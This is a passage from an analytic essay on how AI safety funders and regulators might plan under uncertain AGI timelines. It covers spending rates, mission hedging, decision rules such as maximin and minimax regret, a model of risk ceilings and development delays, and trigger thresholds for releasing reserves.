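They also considered whether someone who expects AGI soon should save for the chance that it comes late, on the grounds that nothing can be done in time if it comes soon. In the model, saving for late arrival was only occasionally the best choice. It required a chance of success that is low now but could rise steeply within a few decades, a low discount rate, and influence that either stays affordable or isn't very important.

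The highest rates don't look very robust. In a later version, Cook replaced most of the single guesses with ranges and looked for a policy that did well on average across them. The best fixed rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are still higher than what funders were spending, but far below 35%.

A second model separated resources that grow, such as skills, people and trust, from immediate help that soon goes out of date. In this model, the funder should put at most about 3% of its resources a year into immediate help if the median arrival is 2040 or 2050, and 5–10% if it is 2030. This is compatible with the main model's result, because much of the spending in the main model builds research that lasts. But the advice to spend faster would be bad if the money went mainly to things that expire.

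Both models leave out a lot. They don't properly count research that other people would do anyway. The authors consider this the biggest weakness, especially for late arrival. The models also treat all funders as one, but a foundation may spend less because it expects another to spend more, and the best schedule for the group may not be the best for any member. Cook says he thought about each of the main model's roughly 40 inputs for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer than that.

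The paper put the wealth of the effective altruism community, then the main source of AI safety money, at about $32 billion. More than half of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed within weeks. The original model assumed that unspent money always grows, but the later version, from the end of November 2022, allowed for losses.

### What funders have spent since

Spending on AI safety has risen steeply. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $550 million from all listed funders in 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected in 2026, with some double counting.

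It is harder to say whether this amounts to 5% or 35% of capital, because that depends on whose capital counts. The 2026 figure would be about 45% of the $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer assumed funders had set aside for AI safety in 2022. But the OpenAI Foundation alone now holds a stake in OpenAI worth $150 billion, according to *USD1 billion is not enough*, a forum post urging the foundation to give faster. The bulletin forecasts that the foundation will spend $250 million on AI safety this year, which is less than 0.2% of the stake's value.

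A commenter on the post objected that if OpenAI builds AGI, the foundation is holding something like humanity's endowment, and spending it before it reaches its full value would be costly. The reply was that by then the money would be irrelevant to the foundation's purpose. And if the stake kept growing a hundredfold every six years, giving away $20 billion a year would use up only about 13% of its eventual value. But if the stake stopped growing, the same giving would exhaust it in under eight years. Still, $20 billion is 80 times what the foundation expected to spend on AI safety in 2026, so it could spend far more than it does without relying on such growth.

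*We need unhobbled donors* makes a similar case for donors in general, arguing that a dollar in 2026 buys things that a dollar in 2028 can't. One of its examples was the run-up to the US midterm elections, which is now over.

The slow spending of earlier years may not have been a mistake. Berger writes that the main obstacle in technical safety used to be a shortage of useful research directions. In early 2025, his team concluded that better AI models had made experiments more productive and that money and talent had become the main limits. His account describes something like a funder waiting for better projects and then speeding up. Cook and Corlouer's model can't represent this because it holds the returns to spending constant.

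Coefficient Giving still has to divide its own budget between preparing for early and late arrival. Grants to existing organisations move money quickly. Helping to found new ones takes far more staff time per dollar, but could create organisations able to absorb much larger sums in 2027 and 2028. Berger said in March that he would put this longer-term growth first if the two conflicted, even if that meant AI giving rose little in 2026. That plan is sensible if the window opens in 2029, but risky if it opens two years earlier. The organisation's spending in August showed that it was by then moving much faster.

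### The argument in 2026

In his essay for Forethought, Ord now argues that governments, civil society and academics do too little to prepare for early arrival. He thinks people who already work on AI safety hedge strongly against it, and may even be making the opposite mistake of betting on it. He isn't sure, because nobody has a full picture of what they are all working on. In the budget example above, the difference between hedging and betting is the difference between the second row and the last.

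Ord thinks the safety community probably undervalues projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, building an organisation or training students. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found AI governance, a field Ord hadn't heard of. It now has hundreds of practitioners. Berger's letter describes a similar case, a $250,000 grant his organisation made in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The first MATS cohort had five fellows. The programme now trains several cohorts a year, each of around 100 fellows, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

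Funders chose to describe these successes, so they don't show what a typical slow project achieves. But a slow project doesn't need very long timelines to be worthwhile. Ord's five-year book kept about 80% of its value on his own forecast and 3% on the much shorter forecast in the previous section, so someone who gives the two equal weight would expect it to keep a little over 40%. A project three times as good as the quick alternative is still worth doing after that reduction.

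Ord points out that if advanced AI doesn't arrive until 2035, the leading AI companies may have changed by then, China may be ahead in chips, and people who warned about arrival in 2027 may have lost their credibility. Long projects should therefore depend as little as possible on who holds power today. Safety advocates can protect their credibility with little effort by giving date ranges instead of single dates.

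On the other hand, plans for early arrival are easier to change. If a funder prepares for 2028 and AI progress slows, the funder has time to make a longer plan. A funder who prepares for 2040 and then learns that the window opens next year doesn't have that time. So preparing for early arrival first usually preserves the option of preparing for late arrival later.

The exception is work that takes many years because its steps must be done in order. More money in 2032 can't replace a doctoral programme that nobody started in 2027, or years of trust between two governments. The lead-time calculation in the previous section showed that delaying any one such project by a year rarely changes the outcome, but a funder who deals with early arrival first every year will put the project off every year. A reasonable compromise is to start the late-arrival work that needs a long sequence of steps and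 leave the rest, such as detailed proposals for governing AI in 2040, until the arrival date is clearer.

The value of success may also depend on the arrival date. Forethought's January 2026 research note, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It defines leverage as the good an effort would do in a given world, setting aside how probable that world is.

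The leverage of work to prevent AI takeover is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Two of the researchers estimated how good that future would be by guessing the chances of avoiding other disasters, such as war or a handful of people seizing control of the world's resources, and multiplying those chances together.

| Full automation by the end of | First researcher's value of the future | Second researcher's value of the future |
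|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both rate arrival in 2035 highest. Arrival in 2027 brings a greater danger of extreme concentration of power, and arrival in 2045 gives authoritarian governments more influence over the outcome. The future is worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much with arrival in 2035 as in 2027. If the two dates are equally likely, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

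The note suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass this test. The case for funders is weaker, because money needs time to turn into new teams, and if AI arrives later, progress during the window will probably be slower, leaving more time to hire AI researchers. The note concludes that work against takeover has the most leverage if full automation is 2 to 10 years away. Direct work has the most leverage towards the short end of that range, and funding towards the long end. Efforts to improve the future in other ways, assuming no takeover, probably have the most leverage if full automation is more than 10 years away, because society is then more likely to survive to benefit from them.

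We can add this as a fourth factor in Cotton-Barratt's formula. Dividing by 1.3 to 1.5 lowers his 3.3 to between about 2.1 and 2.6, and his 0.66 to between about 0.4 and 0.5. The two works use different dates, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the value of the future matters less here than the disagreement over probabilities and future effort. Forethought's researchers don't put much weight on the numbers either, and say that 2027 could have ranked highest if they had made the estimates on a different day.

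The claim about funders already looks a little dated. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes how Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute, led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, 12 days after the first conversation. A funder that fast has more leverage in a short scenario than the note assumed. But the note was about tens of billions of dollars, and nobody has shown that such sums could do much good within a year.

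The advice also differs between people. Somebody who runs a safety team at a leading AI company can affect what happens in 2027, while a first-year student mostly can't. They can therefore be right to prepare for different dates even if they share the same forecast.

### Buying assets that rise when AI does

A funder can also try to have more money in the scenarios where it needs more. Cotra suggested to 80,000 Hours that a foundation could hold shares in Nvidia or other companies exposed to AI, as well as owning chips. If computing becomes very expensive during the window, the shares should have risen too, and selling them would help pay for it. Buying assets that do well when the problem gets worse is known as mission hedging.

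Dickens tested the idea in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* (2022) by asking where a donor's next dollar should go, assuming that money for AI safety becomes more useful in proportion to the speed of AI progress. He found that an ordinary portfolio enlarged with borrowed money usually does better than a mission-hedged one.

He expected a basket of AI shares to return 7% a year, with a standard deviation of 25%. He expected a global mix of shares and bonds to return 5%, with a standard deviation of 9%. An investor who can borrow at 2% can hold about 3.3 times as much of the mix, which raises its standard deviation to 30% and its expected return to about 12%. The basket therefore starts with an expected return about five percentage points lower.

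It can catch up only if it pays off strongly when AI progress is fast. Dickens found an average correlation of about 0.2 between revenue and share prices across dozens of industries. Semiconductor shares tracked AI test scores barely better than the general US stock market did. He concluded that a simple basket would have a correlation of at most 0.3 with AI progress, and a carefully built one probably couldn't exceed 0.5.

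At a correlation of 0.3, if AI progress is one standard deviation faster than expected, the basket's expected return rises by 0.3 × 25%, or 7.5 percentage points, to 14.5%. That is only slightly better than the ordinary portfolio's 12%, which Dickens assumed is uncorrelated with AI progress. At a correlation of 0.2, the two expected returns are equal, even in the kind of year the donor bought the hedge for.

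The result also depends on how much the speed of AI progress varies, since a hedge is useless against something that hardly changes.

| Yearly standard deviation of AI progress | Correlation at which hedging beats the global portfolio |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Under 10% | No plausible correlation |

Dickens's estimates of this standard deviation ranged from 4% to 20%. Even on optimistic assumptions, hedging did worse than a more aggressive ordinary portfolio, which he expected to earn higher returns. He was 70% confident that AI safety donors shouldn't add to such hedges. He also thought that buying the shares might help AI companies grow, which would be another reason not to hedge.

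The borrowing is the weak point. By Dickens's own figures, a well-diversified portfolio at this level of risk would have lost about 85% of its value in the Great Depression and about 70% in 2008. Many foundation boards would refuse that risk, and a similar loss just before the window opened would be disastrous. He accepts that investors who face strict limits on borrowing should probably hedge. A donor who expects AI companies to beat the market has another reason to buy their shares, but that is ordinary investing for profit.

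Cotra's concern is also narrower than the one Dickens tested. Dickens contrasts mission hedging with a bakery that buys wheat futures. If wheat is the bakery's only cost and its profit margin is 10%, a 5% rise in the price of wheat wipes out about half its profit, and the futures follow that price exactly. A funder that plans to spend most of its money on AI labour is much like the bakery, with computing in place of wheat. The value of the chips it owns should follow the cost of computing much more closely than AI shares follow AI progress, so Dickens's criticism weakens the case for owning chips less than the case for owning AI shares.

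His 2022 assumption that almost no donors were hedging against AI progress is also out of date. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth now consists largely of its stake in OpenAI. Berger expects the AI boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy, and Forethought expects the safety community's investments in AI companies to make it fairly rich if AI arrives soon. Much of the field's money already rises and falls with AI, so for many donors, buying more AI shares would only increase an exposure they already have.

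Being able to sell in time may matter more to them. In a forum discussion, *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, an AI investor and donor who was asked whether they had taken any profits out of Anthropic said that illiquidity was a big constraint on their giving, and that investing in start-ups and giving away the proceeds doesn't work too well if AI arrives very soon. Such a donor could start arranging sales, or loans against the shares, well before they need the money.

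## What if nobody can put trustworthy probabilities on the window?

With a 6-month activation lag, the best plan in the worked example fixes about 80% of the budget. That result depends on the 3-month window being twice as likely as the 36-month one, and nobody has evidence for odds like these. Forecasters have studied the date of an intelligence explosion more than the length of the window, yet Kokotajlo gives one before 2029 more than twice the chance that Erdil does. Decision theorists have several methods for choosing a plan without first settling such disagreements, but the methods don't all lead to the same plan.

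### The best worst case and the smallest regret

Under maximin, a rule named after the statistician Abraham Wald, the planner picks the plan whose worst possible result is best. Leonard Savage proposed an alternative, minimax regret, in 1951. Regret is the gap between what a plan achieves in a scenario and what the best plan for that scenario would have achieved. The planner picks the plan whose largest regret across all scenarios is smallest.

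Let f be the share of the budget that goes to fixed preparation. The planner then has 6f units of work in a 3-month window, 6 units in a 12-month window whatever f is, and 30 − 24f units in a 36-month window. The chance of success with W units of work is still W/(W + 10).

| Share fixed | Success, 3 months | Success, 12 months | Success, 36 months | Largest regret | Average success, original probabilities |
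|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 80% | 0.324 | 0.375 | 0.519 | 0.231 | 0.384 |
| 56% | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.375 | 0.750 | 0.375 | 0.300 |

Under maximin, the planner commits everything and holds no reserve. Any plan with a reserve does worst if the window lasts 3 months, and each unit moved into the reserve makes that outcome worse.

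The 12-month window doesn't affect the minimax-regret choice, because every plan does equally well there. In the 3-month window the best possible result is 0.375, so a plan's regret is 0.375 − 6f/(6f + 10), which falls as f rises. In the 36-month window the best possible result is 0.75, so the regret is 0.75 − (30 − 24f)/(40 − 24f), which rises with f. The larger of the two regrets is smallest when they are equal, at f = 5/9 (about 56%). Both are then 12.5 percentage points.

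The rules are sensitive to different things, and the expected-value answer depends on how likely the shortest window is relative to the longest. If the 3-month window is at least four times as likely as the 36-month one, the planner should fix everything, and if it is at most a quarter as likely, the planner should fix nothing.

Maximin depends only on the shortest window the planner considers possible, so a small change in that guess can reverse the plan. A planner who thinks the window could be as short as 11 months would commit the whole budget, while one who thinks it must last at least 13 months would hold the whole budget in reserve.

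Minimax regret is steadier in this example. If the longest window is 24 or 60 months instead of 36, the share to fix moves only to about 58%. The shortest window matters more. If it is 9 months instead of 3, the share falls to about 40%.

A bigger problem with minimax regret is that the choice between two plans can depend on a third plan nobody wants. Suppose a board has two proposals, one that locks in 80% of the budget and one that locks in 40%.

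| Proposals before the board | Largest regret, 80% fixed | Largest regret, 40% fixed | Board prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only these two | 15.2 points | 13.1 points | 40% fixed |
| Also 100% fixed | 15.2 points | 18.1 points | 80% fixed |
| Also 100% fixed and 0% fixed | 23.1 points | 18.1 points | 40% fixed |

The board never chooses either of the extra proposals, but each one reverses the board's preference by raising the standard for one of the windows. Anybody who controls the agenda could exploit this. In the worked example, the planner can avoid the problem by considering every possible split, but real proposals rarely come from a complete list.

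Adding a scenario can matter just as much. Suppose there might also be a 12-month window in which the fixed preparation serves the wrong purpose and contributes nothing. The reserve then produces all the useful work, 6(1 − f) units. Minimax regret now gives 50% fixed instead of 56%. Maximin drops from 100% to 50%, because the planner has to guard equally against the fixed preparation failing and the reserve failing. But adding a scenario in which AI companies refuse to sell their models changes neither answer, because the reserve already produces nothing in the 3-month window.

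### Looking for the conditions in which a plan fails

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed robust decision-making, or RDM, at RAND. It grew partly out of an argument there about combat simulations. In 1982, while a British task force spent two months sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the coming battle. The modellers declined because, they said, their simulations were for insight and not prediction, and the sceptics wondered how useful that insight was.

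Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) explain in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* that analysts usually use models and data to describe a best-estimate future. In RDM, analysts instead use data and imperfect models to find the conditions under which a plan fails.

1. The people making the decision agree on their goals, the plans open to them, what they don't know, and a model that connects these.
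2. A computer runs each plan through hundreds or thousands of scenarios.
3. Analysts search the results for a short description of the scenarios in which a plan fails.
4. They compare the plans, including how likely the bad scenarios would have to be before another plan became the better choice.
5. They amend the plan to deal with its failures, often by adding a way to change course later, and test it again.

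One of the first applications, by Robalino and Lempert in 2000, compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, both together, and neither. They searched for combinations of their model's 30 uncertain inputs that were as different as possible but still fitted the economic record from 1950 to 2000. This produced 1,611 futures, in which emissions by the middle of the century varied by up to a factor of ten. Using both policies had low regret across a wide range of these futures, so people could support that plan without agreeing on which future was likely.

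We can do something similar by hand for the window. The planner sets a target chance of success, then finds the shortest window in which each plan meets it.

| Plan | Target 30% | Target 40% | Target 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% fixed | Any length | Never | Never |
| 80% fixed, 6-month lag | Any length | 15.3 months | 32 months |
| 56% fixed, 6-month lag | 8.1 months | 13.5 months | 21 months |
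| 0% fixed, 6-month lag | 10.3 months | 12.7 months | 16 months |
| 50% fixed, 2-month lag | 4.6 months | 9.3 months | 16 months |

A planner who would accept a 30% chance of success should fix at least 71% of the budget, which meets that target however short the window is. But if the target is 40%, the plan that fixes 80% misses it in any window shorter than about 15 months, and fixing the whole budget never meets it.

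The last row shows the half-and-half plan with the lag cut to 2 months. At every target in the table, this plan does at least as well as fixing 56% or holding everything in reserve with the old lag. It still fails the 40% target in windows shorter than about 9 months. The table also leaves out what it would take to shorten the lag, which the planner would have to compare with the gain.

Analysts can vary several unknowns at once. Suppose companies may sell only weaker models, so that the reserve produces m units of work a month instead of 1. The amended plan then misses the 40% target whenever m × (T − 2) is below about 7.3, where T is the window length in months. It needs a window of 9.3 months with full-strength models and 16.7 months with models half as productive. RDM's search programs look for short descriptions like this when there are too many unknowns to work out by hand. They are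 useful because they point to things the planner can act on, such as negotiating better access to models.

RDM usually leaves the final choice to people. Lempert has continued to argue for this approach, and in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) he warns that relying on predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. A funder who wants a single number will probably find this frustrating, but that number would hide most of what the table shows.

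### How wrong can the best guess be?

Info-gap analysis, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, begins with a best guess and measures how wrong that guess can be before a plan misses its target. If the guess is T₀ months, a plan's robustness is the largest α for which the plan meets the target in every window between T₀ − α and T₀ + α months. The planner prefers the most robust plan.

The method's advice is sensible when the central guess is Cotra's 12 months and the target is 30%. The all-flexible plan needs a window of at least 10.3 months, so its robustness is 1.7 months. Fixing 56% raises the robustness to 3.9 months, and fixing 80% makes the plan safe against any error in the guess.

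Now suppose the best guess is 18 months and the target is 40%. The all-flexible plan has a robustness of 5.3 months, compared with 4.5 for fixing 56% and 2.7 for fixing 80%. The all-flexible plan therefore ranks first under info-gap analysis, even though it achieves nothing if the window lasts 3 months.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich made this the main criticism of the method. Its supporters recommend it for severe uncertainty, when the best guess may be badly wrong, but the analysis works outward from that guess and stops at the first failure. So a plan can look robust near the guess but fail over most of the range. He also argued that the method is a version of maximin, applied to a neighbourhood whose size the analyst varies.

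Any guess about the window's length is probably not very good, and planners can easily test a plan on every length from a few days to several years, so they have little reason to test only lengths near 12 or 18 months. Defenders of testing near a best guess can reply that few planners know nothing, and that it helps to see how quickly a plan gets worse as the guess gets worse. That is fair when the guess is reasonably good.

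### Investments that suit many dates

In a study for RAND, Sarma and colleagues apply robustness to AI policy by separating strategies that make sense only on particular timelines from investments that should be worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050, or through a completely different kind of technology.

For governments, these investments are deep technical expertise, a first-rate ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends in what AI can do, and forums for international coordination. AI companies should invest in safety research and evaluation, and research funders in better forecasting and measurement. The stated reason for expecting the government investments to last is that they build institutions and don't depend on a particular technical design.

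This resembles the staff and legal authority of flexible capacity more than a stockpile, but it still takes time to build. The study warns that many of these preparations may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines, and notes that some leaders of AI companies forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. It recommends starting immediately and prioritizing whatever people can do quickly.

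That warning matters more now than when the study appeared, because forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Patel have since moved their estimates earlier. An evaluation team that needs three years to become competent isn't a robust investment if the window may open in one year. It could become robust if the government borrowed experts from existing organisations. The study's list is based on argument rather than simulated plans, so a planner would still need to find the arrival dates at which each item fails.

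### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

So far, we have assumed that the planner cannot change the window's length. A government could try to lengthen it by slowing AI development, but it would want to know how much the extra time would improve safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this problem without assigning a probability to each possible answer.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a regulator who makes two promises. The first is to keep the hazard rate of catastrophe, meaning irreversible loss of human control over AI, under a ceiling in every month. The second is that regulation will not delay any step in AI capability by more than 12 months, because a rival country might catch up. The regulator must keep both promises even though nobody knows how productive safety research is.

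Development in the model runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. The AI company's computing power doubles every 6 months, and the company divides it between customers (45% at full speed), research to make AI more capable (50%) and safety research (5%). The monthly hazard rate is

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S).

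- h is the danger of operating the current model for a month. It rises as models become more capable.
- k is the danger of each unit of progress in capability, and v is the speed of that progress.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge. Raising it by about 0.69 halves the hazard, both now and for every later model.

The hazard ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% for each. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Cutting it by that factor requires S to reach ln 57, or about 4.05.

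At Gan's reference productivity, putting all computing power into safety adds about 0.236 to S each month. (This uses 20 times the normal share but speeds up learning only 2.7 times, because returns diminish.) Reaching 4.05 therefore takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If safety research is less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as the reference, no policy can keep both promises.

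That calculation leaves no computing power for developing AI. Gan's workable policy, learn-then-replay, allows for both safety research and development. For 12 months the company puts everything into safety research. It then follows the full-speed development path it would otherwise have taken, one year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the same development work needs only 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, leaving 87.5% for safety.

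Learn-then-replay needs a safety-knowledge stock of 4.74, somewhat more than 4.05, because training ever stronger models adds its own danger and doubles the hazard at the last step. It can reach that stock if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the reference, which is 21% above the 0.57 that any policy would need. Gan can't say whether some other policy would work if productivity falls between these two figures.

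At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. At the reference productivity it would leave a risk of only 2%, compared with 75% at full speed. Under this policy, customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. Over two years they lose all of it, because they get nothing until month 30, which would be very hard to defend politically.

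Better evidence about safety research would greatly reduce the services customers lose under the promises. If the regulator could rule out research productivity below the reference, 7.5 months of learning would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1% of five-year services. The remaining risk would again be 8%.

The ceiling doesn't guarantee a risk that low. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would give a 77% chance of catastrophe. The simulated risk is only 8% because the hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end.

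Learning first also depends on early safety knowledge remaining useful for stronger models. If half of it is lost as capability rises, learn-then-replay needs 2.2 times the minimum productivity for any policy, instead of 1.21 times. Gan also looks for the best time to start a 12-month pause for safety work in four cases. In the two where no knowledge is lost, the pause should start at the beginning. If half the knowledge is lost, the best start is about two months in, but the gain over starting at once is negligible. If stronger models also triple the productivity of safety research, the best start is about month 9, but waiting until then cuts the risk by only about three percentage points more than starting at once.

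Simpler rules still leave either safety or development time uncertain. If a government fixes how much computing power goes to each use, it knows how long development will take but not how safe it will be. Gan's version of such a rule delays completion by a year. If safety research achieved nothing, the rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer operating dangerous models. A risk ceiling limits the danger but leaves the development time uncertain. If safety research is half as productive as in the reference case, enforcing the ceiling by slowing development requires a 25-month delay. At a quarter of the reference productivity, the delay is 52 months.

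Gan says the main inputs are judgments, not estimates. They come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, whose members include Kokotajlo and Lifland. The group offered the 18 months, the 75% and a risk of about 40% under good regulation "for the sake of example". It also estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Gan calculated the reference productivity by assuming that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, so the figure isn't based on measurements of actual research.

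Others think the danger at full speed is much lower, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%. A lower starting figure would reduce the remaining risk but leave the 0.57 and 0.69 unchanged, provided the regulator lowered the ceiling in proportion. The model also assumes that companies obey and that regulators can measure the hazard and tell safety research from other research. The arithmetic of the two promises seems more useful than the 8%, because a regulator can redo it with other inputs.

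### Speed limits that change with the evidence

In Gan's model, the regulator doesn't know how well safety research works. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator who doesn't know what an AI company is learning or how much it cares about harm to others. The technology is either good or bad, and the company can expand it but never scale it back. People learn whether it is good or bad partly by expanding it and partly by waiting.

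One proposal is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period. The regulator sets the cap by working out, from public information alone, what it would do if it controlled the technology itself. The cap then rises faster or slower as new information arrives. The company may still advance more slowly than the cap allows.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences their model allows. This is because the company might have no private information, in which case the regulator can't do better than its own best plan. A company that does have private information also won't make things worse by staying below the cap.

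An invented example shows why. Suppose a technology would bring society a benefit of 10 if good and a harm of 30 if bad, and the company developing it gets the full benefit but bears only half of the harm. Society should go ahead if the chance that the technology is good is above 75%, but the company would go ahead above 60%. If the company holds back, it must think the chance is below 60%, so society should want it to hold back too. The proof extends this to a company that holds back to learn more.

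The speed limit also remains credible. Among policies with this guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to replace partway through, as long as the number of technology levels is finite. That could matter a lot in a short window, because a company that expected the rules to change might race ahead before they did.

But the worst case covers only some of the unknowns. The regulator and the company start with the same probability that the technology is good, and the height of the cap depends on that probability. Someone who starts at 95% would set a much looser cap than someone who starts at 50%, and the theorem doesn't show which starting probability is right.

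### The probabilities hidden in the scenarios

That starting probability illustrates a general objection to these methods, that planners who claim to do without probabilities reintroduce them when they choose scenarios. A planner who lists windows of 3, 12 and 36 months has already decided to ignore a window of three days. Similarly, Gan's regulator has to rule out a productivity below 0.69, and someone has to judge when the evidence is good enough to do that.

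The worked example supports the objection, because a planner who follows minimax regret or maximin spends the money as if they had beliefs about how likely each window is, whether or not they do. Minimax regret requires fixing 5/9 of the budget, which is what an expected-value planner would do if the 3-month and 36-month windows were equally likely. Maximin gives the same plan as believing that the short window is at least four times as likely as the long one.

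Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), gives a more realistic example by applying minimax regret to 13 possible versions of how safety research works. The regulator chooses a fixed division of computing power without knowing which version is true. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't also make AI more capable, not knowing adds at most 0.15 percentage points of catastrophe risk at the main budget. Including the other three raises the largest regret to 5.9 points, if customers can use all the computing power that research no longer needs at the end. Most of that regret therefore comes from the decision to include those three. The 0.15-point figure also depends on which divisions are on the grid, because Gan compares each choice only with others on it.

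Choosing scenarios requires much weaker judgments than assigning probabilities to them. Two people can agree that a 3-month window is possible while disagreeing about how likely it is. Once the scenarios are chosen, the planner can test each plan against a range of probabilities. The table below keeps the chance of a 12-month window at 40% and divides the remaining 60% between the other two scenarios.

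| Odds of a 3-month window against a 36-month one | 100% fixed | 80% fixed | 56% fixed | 0% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 0.375 | 0.368 | 0.345 | 0.240 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.375 | 0.403 | 0.413 | 0.375 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.375 | 0.438 | 0.480 | 0.510 |

Anywhere in this range, fixing 56% comes within 3 percentage points of the best plan. Fixing 80% can fall short of the best plan by about 7 points, and fixing everything can fall short by 13.5. This is a good reason to fix about 56% for someone who doesn't know whether the short window is four times as likely as the long one or only a quarter as likely. Someone confident that the odds are at least 2 to 1 in favour of the short window should fix 80% or more.

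This reply seems right, though incomplete. It makes the remaining judgments visible and shows which of them change the decision, but it can't help with a scenario that nobody thought of. In the worked example, the share that maximin would fix halves once we include the possibility that fixed preparation serves the wrong purpose. Varying the odds on the window's length, however widely, would not have revealed that possibility. A planner could ask people who dislike the plan to suggest scenarios, since they have the most reason to look for one in which it fails.

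## How can the moment to switch be fixed in advance?

A reserve has its calculated value only if somebody uses it in time. In the worked example, a planner who fixes half the budget and holds the rest in reserve, with an activation lag of two months, has a 0.415 chance of success. Fixing the whole budget gives a 0.375 chance. If the planner with the reserve spends four months deciding whether the window has really opened, the chance falls to 0.371, slightly below the chance from fixing the whole budget. If the planner never uses the reserve, the chance is 0.231.

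A planner can guard against this by choosing in advance an observable condition, called a trigger, at which they will take a stated action. To set a trigger, they have to decide how much evidence is enough.

### A 10% chance can be enough

Let q be the probability that the window is opening. Acting on a false alarm costs F, and missing a real opening costs M. If the planner acts, the average cost is (1 − q) × F. If the planner does nothing, the average cost is q × M. Acting is therefore better when q × M is larger than (1 − q) × F, which means when

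q > F/(F + M).

If missing the opening would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the planner should act once the probability that the opening has arrived reaches 10%. The trigger is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad. A planner who acts at exactly 10% will be wrong nine times out of ten, even when that is the best policy. The people who will judge the decision afterwards should probably agree to this beforehand.

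F depends largely on what a false alarm uses up. A funder who spends the whole reserve on a false alarm has nothing left when the window opens, so F may be almost as large as M, and the trigger should then be close to 50%. If the funder could respond with a tenth of the reserve, F would be much smaller and the trigger much lower.

The rule compares acting now with never acting. A planner who can reconsider next month may do better to wait a little past the threshold, if good evidence is expected soon and a month's delay does little harm.

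### Allowing for the lag

A reserve that takes six months to start is useful on the first day of the window only if the planner starts it six months earlier. The planner therefore compares the trigger with the chance that the window opens within the start-up time. The table gives this chance for the two hazard rates used earlier, 69% a year for Lifland and his colleagues and 11% (probably too low) for Erdil.

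| Activation lag | Chance of opening within the lag, at 69% a year | Chance of opening within the lag, at 11% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 2 months | 11% | 2% |
| 6 months | 29% | 5% |
| 12 months | 50% | 10% |

With a 10% trigger, someone who accepts the higher rate should start now if the reserve takes two months or more. Someone who accepts the lower rate should start now only if it takes about a year. Planners with slow reserves have to act on weaker evidence and will have more false alarms. A shorter lag therefore adds months of work inside the window and lets the planner wait for a clearer sign.

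A board that looks at the evidence every three months will notice, on average, about a month and a half after a trigger has been passed, and should add that delay to the lag.

Acting in stages reduces the loss from a false alarm. Suppose a full response would waste 100 if the alarm were false, while missing the opening would mean a loss of 900. The planner could first spend 10 on the slow parts, such as negotiating access to AI models and agreeing which projects to fund. This step is worth taking once the probability that the alarm is real passes 10/910, or about 1%. The other 90 can wait until it passes 90/990, or about 9%. This only works if the cheap first step removes most of the delay. If the slowest part is expensive, such as building a data centre, the planner still has to commit early.

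Cotra applies similar reasoning to slowing AI down. She told 80,000 Hours that she would want many small pauses and redirections of AI labour. Inching forward seems safer to her than stopping for ten years and then allowing a sudden jump.

### How London plans for a rising sea

Flood planners have worked out how to make decisions in advance without knowing when they will need them. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out an eight-step method that combines two earlier ones, and tries it on the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. The Environment Agency's plan for the Thames Estuary, first published in 2012, works in much the same way and has been running longer.

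1. Describe the system and define success in measurable terms. For central London, one measure is protection against a storm tide that has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year.
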